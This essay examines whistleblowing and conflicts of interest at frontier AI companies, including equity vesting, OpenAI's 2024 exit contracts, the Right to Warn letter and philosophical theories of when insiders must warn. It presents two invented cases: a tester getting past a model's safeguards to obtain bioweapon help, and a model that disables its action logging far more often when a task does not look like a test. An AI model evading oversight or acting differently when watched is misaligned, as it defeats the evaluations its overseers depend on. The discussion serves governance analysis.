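# Warning about AI risk with money at stake: whistleblowing and conflicts of interest in AI companies

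## What counts as a conflict of interest, and what as whistleblowing?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees test those models, read the results and take part in decisions about release, mostly out of public view, so they often learn of a danger before anyone else. Many of them also own shares in the company, so their wealth depends partly on whether customers, investors and governments think its products are safe. Several of the companies themselves warn that AI could cause a catastrophe while they sell AI and raise money to build more of it. Whether these people and firms should speak up, and how far anyone should believe them, depends on two ideas much older than the AI industry. One is the conflict of interest, which medicine and public administration have worked out in detail, and the other is whistleblowing, which belongs mostly to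 business ethics and employment law.

Both issues arise in an invented case. A researcher joined a frontier AI company eight months ago to test models before release. In one test, she words her requests to get around a new model's safeguards, and the model gives her very effective help with making a biological weapon. Her manager thinks the test exaggerates the danger, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. The model launches in three weeks. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, and in four months she will receive the first part of a large share grant. The test result comes from *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research group LawAI, which uses it as an example of a danger that an employee might want to report even though the company has broken no law.

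### What the researcher owns

Equity is a stake in the company that an employee holds as shares, options (rights to buy shares later at a price set when the options are granted) or similar units. A grant of equity vests, meaning that it becomes the employee's own in steps, often over four years. Nothing vests before a first date, called the cliff.

Suppose the researcher's grant is 4,800 shares over 48 months, with a cliff at twelve months. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets no shares. At twelve months, 1,200 shares vest at once, and 100 more vest every month after that. At $200 a share, the shares that vest at the cliff are worth $240,000, and those that vest each later month are worth $20,000. Cliffs differ between firms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes new staff wait six months, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says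 He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because no stock exchange trades them and the company usually restricts private sales. Employees wait for the company to list its shares or hold a tender offer, a sale organised by the company in which investors buy employees' shares at a set price. That price depends on what investors think of the company at the time, so an employee who hopes to sell has a financial interest in news about the company in the months before the sale.

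### Conflict of interest

The usual starting point is a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. He defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions that tend to give a secondary interest undue influence over someone's professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the person's role obliges them to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 National Academies chapter on medicine that draws on Thompson, explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts people more than other secondary interests do.

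The researcher's primary interest is an accurate account of what the model did, and her secondary interest is the grant. On this definition she already has a conflict of interest, before she has decided anything and even if the money never sways her. The National Academies committee stressed that finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation, not the person. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive, and a financial interest can influence people without their noticing.

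Her conflict of interest becomes misconduct if she buries the result to protect her shares. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* similarly treat a case as misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption, rather than a conflict of interest, once a private interest has actually compromised an official's duty.

The OECD also distinguishes between actual, potential and apparent conflicts. Its guidelines concern public officials, but the labels also apply to company employees. The researcher's conflict is actual, because her shares could improperly influence her current duties. A colleague in payroll with the same shares has a potential conflict, which would become actual if he moved to the testing team. A tester has only an apparent conflict if he turned down all equity but everyone assumes he owns shares.

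A conflict can be "actual" in this scheme even if the money has changed nobody's mind. People often assume otherwise, so the National Academies committee objected to contrasting actual with perceived conflicts, because the contrast suggests that nothing is wrong until the money influences somebody. The committee also worried that loose talk about apparent conflicts would let badly informed critics accuse people who had acted properly.

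The committee judges the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more freedom to decide. The potential harm is greater when the stakes are higher and more people are affected, and smaller when someone independent checks the work. One of the committee's examples is equity in a small biotechnology firm, which can rise sharply in value or become worthless depending on the result of a clinical trial. A safety tester who holds shares in her AI company is in a rather similar position. She can interpret an ambiguous result either way, and an error could hurt a great many people. Having an outsider review the test would make her conflict less severe even if she kept her shares.

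The medical analogy is imperfect because doctors have a recognised duty to patients, which licensing boards enforce, while AI researchers have no licence and no settled professional code. Their primary interest is therefore debatable. A tester's is clear enough, since her job is to find out what the model does. A founder can reply that making money for shareholders is itself a duty. But anyone who makes a public statement about danger invites people to rely on it. The primary interest is then the statement's accuracy, which the money puts at risk, whatever else the speaker owes shareholders.

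### Whistleblowing

The researcher's promise of confidentiality creates a different problem. If she keeps it, people may come to harm, but if she breaks it, she fails in a duty to her employer. The National Academies committee called this a conflict of obligation. Its example is a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease and may infect someone else. Both of the doctor's obligations are real duties rather than temptations, and either might have to come first. Whistleblowing arises from this second kind of conflict, although people who face it often have money at stake too.

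*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gave the definition that later research mostly uses. It defines whistleblowing as the disclosure, by present or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to someone who may be able to act. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a launch is not blowing the whistle. An employee who dislikes something the organisation has every right to do is not blowing the whistle either. Near and Miceli treat that as another form of dissent.

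Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrower meaning, based on the dilemma of divided loyalty. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jubb's definition in full. The disclosure must be deliberate and optional, get onto the public record, and come from someone with privileged access to the organisation's information. It must concern serious wrongdoing, "actual, suspected or anticipated", that the organisation controls, and it must go to an outside body that could correct it.

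If the researcher takes her result over her manager's head to the company's safety committee, she could count as a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition, but not under Jubb's, because she hasn't disclosed anything outside the company. If her contract obliges her to report dangerous results, Jubb's definition also excludes her because it requires that she choose freely to disclose. Near and Miceli, however, expressly include people whose job is to raise the alarm, such as internal auditors.

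Jubb's definition of whistleblowing does not include motive, so a person who has a conflict of interest, or who wants revenge or a reward, can still be a whistleblower. Mixed motives seem to be normal in practice. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found apparent moral reasons in at least 87% of their cases and financial ones in 27%. They took the 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the figures describe people who became well known and whose reports had some effect.

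#### Lawbreaking and lawful danger

Someone can check a report of lawbreaking by comparing the conduct with the statute, and there is usually an authority whose job is to do this. A warning about a lawful danger cannot be checked against a statute, so the researcher would have to persuade people that the risk is real and too large to accept. Competent colleagues may disagree with her on both points.

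Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, includes "hazardous activities" in its definition of whistleblowing, according to *Whistleblowing in financial practice*. A European definition in *The role of whistleblowers in protecting the safety and integrity of the food supply* covers any "threat or harm to the public interest". Legal protection has often been narrower. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that many whistleblower laws centre on violations of law, and that a company might break no law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. They wrote before California passed its own statute on frontier models.

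#### Inside the company, to a regulator, or in public

An internal report gives away no secrets and reaches the people who can delay the launch, but they probably hold shares too. If a regulator with the right remit exists, it can keep information confidential and may have powers to investigate. A public statement reaches everyone, including competitors and people who want to misuse the model. LawAI warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help bad actors or foreign powers reproduce it.

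Whistleblowers tend to turn increasingly to people outside their organisation. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports went to someone outside, and more than 80% of the last reports did.

Two kinds of contract restrict what an insider may say in public. A nondisclosure agreement forbids her to reveal confidential information, such as the test result. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company at all, even on the basis of facts that anyone can read in a newspaper. With only the first, she could still leave and call the company reckless, as long as she kept the test out of it. With the second she could not. (OpenAI, until the terms became public in 2024, required departing staff to accept both or give up vested equity.)

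### The resignation letter

Public resignations over AI risk fit these definitions poorly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years on the early training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. In the thread, quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Scoop* (2026), an article for the news site Axios, Mills called him a whistleblower.

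Coxon fits the description of a whistleblower in that he was an insider without the power to stop anything, but it is doubtful that the rest applies. The race between AI companies is public knowledge, so his thread disclosed little beyond his account of what his colleagues think. According to The Free Press Journal, he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. No single employer controls the race, and he proposed coordination between the companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

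This does not count as whistleblowing under Jubb's definition, which requires wrongdoing that one organisation controls. It might count under Near and Miceli's, because they let the whistleblower judge what is illegitimate, and someone might consider the whole AI race immoral. But they also distinguish "voice" (protest) from "exit" (departure), and a public resignation is both.

Calling Coxon a "whistleblower" stretches the word and leads readers to expect hidden evidence, when Coxon mostly offered a judgment about facts that were already public. "Public warning" is more exact, and the term doesn't belittle what Coxon said, because an argument from known facts can be sound without a leak.

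### Who gains when a warning is believed

Coxon's finances show how one person can have interests on several sides. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he took none with him. He still owns equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. That is true, but a warning that hurt only Anthropic might have helped him as an OpenAI shareholder. In his warning, he accused both companies.

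The table gives the usual direction for each kind of speaker and why it might be wrong. An investor bets against a firm by selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less. An award-seeker is an informant who hopes for a share of a penalty. Beri and Baker note that US securities and commodity-trading regulators pay 10–30% of the sanction.

| Speaker | If people believe the warning | Why the direction is disputed |
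|---|---|---|
| Employee with shares | Loses if sales, funding or a launch suffer | Gains if investors take danger as a sign of a powerful product |
| Founder | Loses in the same way, on a far larger holding | May gain a name for responsibility and a say in regulation |
| Company | Loses customers, or faces delay and lawsuits | May gain attention, or rules that smaller rivals cannot afford |
| Former employee now at a rival | Gains if only the old employer suffers | Loses if the whole industry suffers, or if they kept old shares |
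| Investor betting for the firm | Loses if the share price falls | Gains if the warning makes the technology look valuable |
| Investor betting against the firm | Gains if the share price falls | Loses if the price rises instead |
| Award-seeker | Gains a part of any penalty | Gains nothing if the danger is lawful |
| Safety nonprofit dependent on donors | Gains donations and attention | Loses if the alarm proves false, or if its donors' wealth is in AI shares |

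People disagree about whether employees, founders and companies gain or lose financially by warning about AI risk, since some critics hold that talk of catastrophe advertises the product and raises valuations. Coxon evidently expected that suspicion, because he added that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

Whether a warning could also promote the company depends largely on its content. "AI may soon outperform people at almost everything" can attract investors as well as frighten readers, but "This model helped a tester to make a biological weapon, and it launches in three weeks" is hard to read as an advertisement. The researcher's warning would be specific like the second example, and nearly all the financial consequences of giving it four months before the vesting cliff would be losses for the researcher.

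## How do equity and exit contracts discourage warnings?

A researcher who gives a warning four months before her first shares vest risks losing them. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could also lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Former staff gave a journalist hundreds of pages of paperwork showing how this worked.

### The exit agreement

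OpenAI was then a private company worth some $80 billion, and its employees often received most of their pay as equity. When they left, the company sent them a general release, a contract in which they gave up legal claims against it. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), an article for the news site Vox, reported that the contract also forbade them ever to criticise OpenAI or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

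Companies that ask departing staff for promises like these usually pay for them, for instance with a few months' salary. OpenAI offered only equity the employee already owned. In Vox's second article on the contracts, a California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

The paperwork set tight deadlines. One standard letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their shares, and in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him he could not take part in future tender offers, which would have left him almost no way to sell the shares.

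### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's apology

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the company's exit contract. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the equity he had given up was probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7–2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

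Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so for his $1.7 million or more he got only the freedom to make criticisms that revealed nothing he had learned in confidence.

Piper's article appeared on 17 May. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Piper's sources took this for a change of policy, but when she asked, the spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality". The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he hadn't known about it and should have.

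Vox then published documents that made this hard to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that holds employees' equity. One clause cancelled the vested shares of departing employees who did not sign a release within 60 days. Other clauses let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero and decide who could sell in tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter containing the 60-day condition. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

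How much Altman knew is disputed. His signature shows that he approved the papers, but he may not have read every clause. In a court declaration in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that stood to gain if people believed him, but he had also seen firsthand how OpenAI's leaders dealt with staff.

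Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless it had also promised not to disparage them. It wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore kept the shares he thought he had given up.

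### Why an unused threat can still silence people

OpenAI may well be right that it never took anyone's shares, but the threat could still do harm, as a calculation with numbers close to Kokotajlo's shows.

Suppose a family owns $2.0 million, of which $1.7 million (85%) is vested equity. The employee thinks that if she criticises the company, there is a 20% chance it will cancel the equity. Her expected loss is 0.2 × $1.7 million, or $0.34 million. But losing nearly everything hurts more than that average suggests. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. Under that assumption, the certain loss *L* that would be as bad as the gamble satisfies (in millions of dollars):

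ln(2.0 − *L*) = 0.8 ln(2.0) + 0.2 ln(0.3)

The right-hand side equals the logarithm of about 1.37, so *L* is about $0.63 million. She should be as reluctant to speak as if criticism carried a fixed price of $0.63 million, nearly twice the expected loss. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

| Chance of losing the equity | Expected loss | Equally bad certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.09 million | $0.18 million |
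| 10% | $0.17 million | $0.35 million |
| 20% | $0.34 million | $0.63 million |
| 50% | $0.85 million | $1.23 million |

An employee who gives a warning bears the whole risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so even a 5% chance of losing her shares might be enough to keep her quiet. If all her colleagues reason the same way, nobody criticises the company and it never has to cancel any shares. The lack of cancellations therefore doesn't show whether employees are obeying the threat or not taking it seriously.

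The secrecy clause made the probability harder to judge, because a departing employee couldn't easily ask former colleagues what had happened to them. A seven-day deadline also left little time to find a lawyer who might have said that a court would probably not enforce the contract.

The result depends on the employee's other wealth. For a colleague with $20 million in total, the same 20% chance of losing $1.7 million is only as bad as a certain loss of $0.35 million, barely more than the expected loss. If the first employee counts $3 million of future earnings as wealth, her equivalent certain loss drops from $0.63 million to about $0.40 million. The threat works best on people who have little besides their shares and doubt that they could earn the money again.

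The threat of losing equity evidently didn't influence everyone. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl, one former employee who had signed recalled never considering that OpenAI could take back equity. Fear of a financial penalty hadn't affected this person's decisions, but wanting a reputation for keeping agreements probably had.

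### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and have only weak duties to tell governments anything. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and ordinary whistleblower laws did little for people who warned of lawful dangers. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

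1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take concerns about risk to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
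4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for companies, because they would sometimes have to tolerate a leak. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. They did not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee and her company could easily disagree about both.

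Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six were anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

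Some readers found it short on detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. Platformer suggested that the signatories' contracts might explain the lack of detail. That is plausible, but it also shows how confidentiality damages a warning even when someone gives one, because the public cannot tell whether a witness has no evidence or is not allowed to reveal it.

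### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The next challenge was a complaint by one or more current or former OpenAI employees to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces the laws protecting investors. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) describes how their law firm filed the formal complaint and then, on 1 July, sent the agency's chair a letter pressing for an immediate investigation. The letter leaked within two weeks.

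KKC's press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep secret the agreements that contained violations, and give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and present staff about their right to report.

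The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, a regulation under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law. The rule, printed in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication. The rule makes an exception for certain information connected with a lawyer's representation of a client.

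The SEC can penalize a company for a contract's wording without finding anyone the contract silenced. SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) describes the agency's first case about such wording. The engineering firm KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The agency found no apparent instance in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting. KBR still paid $130,000 because the wording could have discouraged people, just as the threat of losing equity can even if no one carries it out.

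Being private did not exempt OpenAI from the rule. The SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making some departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. In one case, a federal court in New York rejected critics' argument that the agency exceeded its powers by applying the rule to every "person", according to the National Law Review.

The rule protects much less than the Right to Warn letter asked for, because it covers only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. The researcher could use it if her company had told investors that the model was safe while hiding her test result. It would not protect a post on X, or a report to a health agency about a danger that involved no securities violation.

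In August 2024 Senator Charles Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had allowed it. Grassley (2024) also asked for a copy of any revised agreements and for the number and outcome of any SEC investigations. According to AIWI, the SEC has not said publicly whether it acted on the complaint.

### Who was bound, and who was released

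AIWI repeats an estimate from Scholl's post that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements, but there is no confirmed count. Only five had publicly confirmed their release from the agreements. The post's title refers to "warrant canaries", statements by internet companies that they had never received a secret government order for customer data. If such a statement disappeared, customers could guess that an order had arrived. Similarly, if former employees who were free to speak said so, the silence of the others would suggest that they were still bound.

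But silence did not reliably show who was still bound. One former employee explained in the comments that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on disparagement without clearly lifting the duty to keep the agreement secret, so the employee had to ask the company for permission to mention the release. Piper commented that she was confident OpenAI had released most people. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand later told her they were free, and many others confirmed the same. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but in the cases she knew of, OpenAI released them when they asked. She said the main exceptions were people with mutual agreements, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

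Scholl and his co-author were especially concerned about at least 12 former employees who now worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations. Some may never have signed an agreement, but any who had were advising the public about OpenAI while under an undisclosed promise not to criticise it. One commenter, who had a financial interest in OpenAI and had signed such an agreement, doubted that it would have constrained them much, because people in these jobs usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway. This is almost impossible to check, because the contracts are secret and someone who is bound by one behaves the same way as someone who avoids criticism out of tact.

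Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, though on milder terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish conceded that this conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, McCandlish wrote, but the company would continue to honour mutual agreements.

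The text of one such agreement is public. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he left Anthropic in 2022 after six months and accepted cash in return for a mutual non-disparagement agreement. He had no equity to lose, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The contract allowed him to report crimes and regulatory breaches and to make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law. Both sides had to keep its existence confidential. Anthropic released him when he asked. He had little to say against the company, but he thought in hindsight that he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

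OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and by November 2026 a whistleblower bill for AI employees was still pending in Congress, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Pressures that need no contract

Removing a non-disparagement clause doesn't protect the researcher's unvested shares. If her company dismisses her before the vesting cliff, she gets none of her grant, and the company never has to mention her warning. Even just after the cliff, three quarters of the grant is still unvested. Someone who resigns to speak gives up whatever hasn't vested, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic before anything had vested.

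Employees with vested shares still depend on the company while it controls their opportunities to sell. OpenAI told Vox in 2024 that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, but this was not a binding promise. A stock-market listing would weaken the company's hold because shareholders could sell to anyone once any initial restrictions ended. In October 2026, OpenAI was preparing for a listing expected in 2027, according to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian news report *OpenAI защити решението да уволни трима изследователи по безопасността на изкуствения интелект*.

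Career concerns can also discourage warnings. Only a few companies can offer work on the most capable models, and their managers may hesitate to hire someone who criticised a previous employer. The later careers of some Right to Warn signatories are mildly reassuring. Saunders and Ziegler later joined Anthropic, and Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind. But they were established researchers who revealed no secrets, so a junior employee who publishes a test result may not fare as well.

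The former employee who had not worried about losing equity thought that companies' informal power mattered more than non-disparagement clauses. A company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, apply its confidentiality rules to them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. This person added that, fear aside, many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts, and that public criticism could make them look like campaigners.

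If a company sponsors a foreign employee's visa, dismissal may threaten her right to live in the country as well as her income. She may have to find another sponsor quickly or leave. This makes the threat of dismissal far more serious for her than for a colleague who is a citizen, though there is little direct evidence of how often it keeps AI researchers quiet.

Loyalty can also keep people silent, and it is harder to condemn. An employee may like her colleagues, believe in the company's mission and think a scandal would help a less careful rival. Her colleagues also own shares, so a warning just before a tender offer could reduce the value of their savings as well as hers.

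### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep many things secret. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. LawAI warned that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and methods by hiring one of its employees. Firms would then have less reason to invest in research. The Right to Warn signatories accepted this in part, since they made an exception for trade secrets.

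Governments may want the same information. OpenAI trains its staff to expect spies who use bribes, eavesdrop in cafés or start romances, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI провежда обучение за разпознаване на шпиони, включително съблазнителки*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. UA.News' *Працівники OpenAI роками попереджали про прогалини в безпеці* reported that in October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder hidden in a meeting room used by the company's leaders. The charge is unproven. The article also describes employees who wanted more secrecy and had warned management before the end of 2022 that too many people could see the company's code.

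Confidentiality can even help safety work. A company is more likely to show unreleased models and embarrassing test results to researchers, including outside evaluators, if it trusts them not to publish everything they see.

This does little to justify non-disparagement clauses, because a nondisclosure agreement already protects the company's secrets. The argument for them is that a bitter former employee can damage a company with one-sided accusations that it may be unable to answer without revealing personal details or inviting a lawsuit. In an ordinary employment dispute, a company may reasonably pay an employee not to disparage it, if she can refuse the money and still keep what she has earned. The argument is weaker when the criticism concerns a danger to the public, and it doesn't justify hiding the agreement from people who rely on the employee's opinion.

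One idea from the discussion of Scholl's post would let insiders contradict a company without revealing its secrets. The company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given capability level until it had a particular safeguard, and employees could anonymously attach public objections to them. If the researcher's company had published "We tested this model and found no serious biological risk", she could object to that sentence without describing how she got around the safeguards.

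## When may an insider warn the public, and when must they?

Even an insider with nothing to lose by speaking would have to decide whether she should, because she has promised to keep the company's secrets and a public warning can do harm if she is wrong. Philosophers have argued about this problem for more than forty years, mostly with engineers and dangerous products in mind. Their theories disagree about the following invented case.

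An evaluator at a frontier AI company gives a new model 500 tasks, each in one version that looks like a test and another that looks like ordinary work for a customer. The model switches off the software that records its actions in five of the test versions and 45 of the customer versions. The evaluator suspects that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, in which case the company's safety results are weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Her managers reply that the customer versions are longer and vaguer, which might explain the difference. She thinks there is a 30% chance that her suspicion is right. The release is lawful and two weeks away. She has told her manager and the head of research, who intend to go ahead.

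### Loyalty, dissent and accusation

Many business ethicists assume that employees owe their firm some loyalty, and that whistleblowing is therefore wrong unless something outweighs that duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* contrasts this with Ronald Duska's view that employment is just an exchange of labour for money and creates no such duty. Even if Duska is right, the evaluator signed a confidentiality agreement, and that promise still gives her some reason to stay silent.

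In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok argues that whistleblowers do three things at once, each with its own obligations. They dissent from a decision, so they should check their facts. They break with colleagues who expected their loyalty, so they should first look for a way to fix the problem from inside. They also accuse particular people of neglect or abuse, so they should be fair to the people they name and have in mind a specific danger that is present or close, rather than a vague foreboding.

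The evaluator's concern is specific and urgent, and she has raised it with her managers. But it would be unfair to accuse the head of research of recklessness, because the innocent explanation of the results may be correct. She could publicly disagree with the release without accusing anyone of bad faith. Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade described a more distant danger and didn't single out a product, so on Bok's account it was closer to a prediction than to whistleblowing.

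### De George's five conditions

The best-known test comes from Richard De George, an American philosopher who wrote it for engineers worried about an unsafe product. In the wording that Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, an engineer may go public if three conditions hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. She has made her concerns known to her superiors.
3. Her immediate superiors have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

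She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

De George demands more for whistleblowing to be a duty than for it to be permissible, partly because whistleblowers often suffer for speaking out, and morality doesn't normally require people to make huge sacrifices for others. The strength of the duty therefore depends partly on what a person would lose by speaking out. An evaluator who would lose her visa along with her job has a weaker duty than a wealthy colleague with the same evidence.

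If the evaluator takes the first condition literally, she cannot go public, because she doesn't know that the model *will* do serious harm. She meets the second condition but not the third, since nobody has told the board. Competent colleagues dispute her reading of the results, so she probably fails the fourth. She has no strong evidence that a warning would prevent anything, so she fails the fifth.

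Other versions of the test are looser. The teaching notes *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, written for a case at Hughes Aircraft, require only a "substantial threat" of serious harm and, for a duty to warn, a "reasonable chance of success". TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* requires the whistleblower to try internal procedures only as far as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. Under these versions, a 30% chance that a powerful model evades its safety tests might well be enough. The evaluator should write to the board now, but if the directors haven't answered by the day before release, she needn't wait for their next meeting to warn the public.

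The looser wording makes more sense for new technology. Hardly anyone can show in advance that an untried product will cause harm, so the stricter wording would rule out most warnings until people had been hurt.

Whether she meets the fourth condition also depends on what she claims. She can't convince an impartial observer that the model is deceptive. But she can show from her records that it behaved differently in the two versions of the tasks and that nobody yet knows why, so the safety results don't establish how it will behave with customers. An impartial observer could accept this narrower claim, which is enough to argue for a delay.

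### Davis and complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thought that the standard theory, of which De George's is the main example, didn't fit the facts about real whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he tested his own theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly had warned managers about the rockets' seals a year before the January 1986 launch, and he and other engineers advised against launching. The seals failed and the crew of seven died. Boisjoly later testified to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster.

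Davis had three objections to the standard theory. It explains whistleblowing as a duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. It requires a harm to prevent, but Boisjoly's testimony came too late to save the crew. It also requires good reason to expect success, but whistleblowers often fail.

Defenders of the standard theory can answer the second objection fairly well, because testimony about one accident may prevent the next. They can also reply that De George never asks for unlimited sacrifice. The third objection is harder to answer. If an insider has a duty only when she has strong evidence that she will succeed, companies can remove the duty by ignoring everyone who speaks up.

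Davis observed that whistleblowers are usually involved in the activity they reveal. He therefore based their duty on avoiding complicity in a wrong, rather than on preventing harm. On his theory, an insider must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suitable who represents it, when all of these conditions hold:

1. She learned it through her work for the organisation.
2. She belongs to the organisation voluntarily.
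3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
4. She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she doesn't speak.
5. She has good grounds for both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

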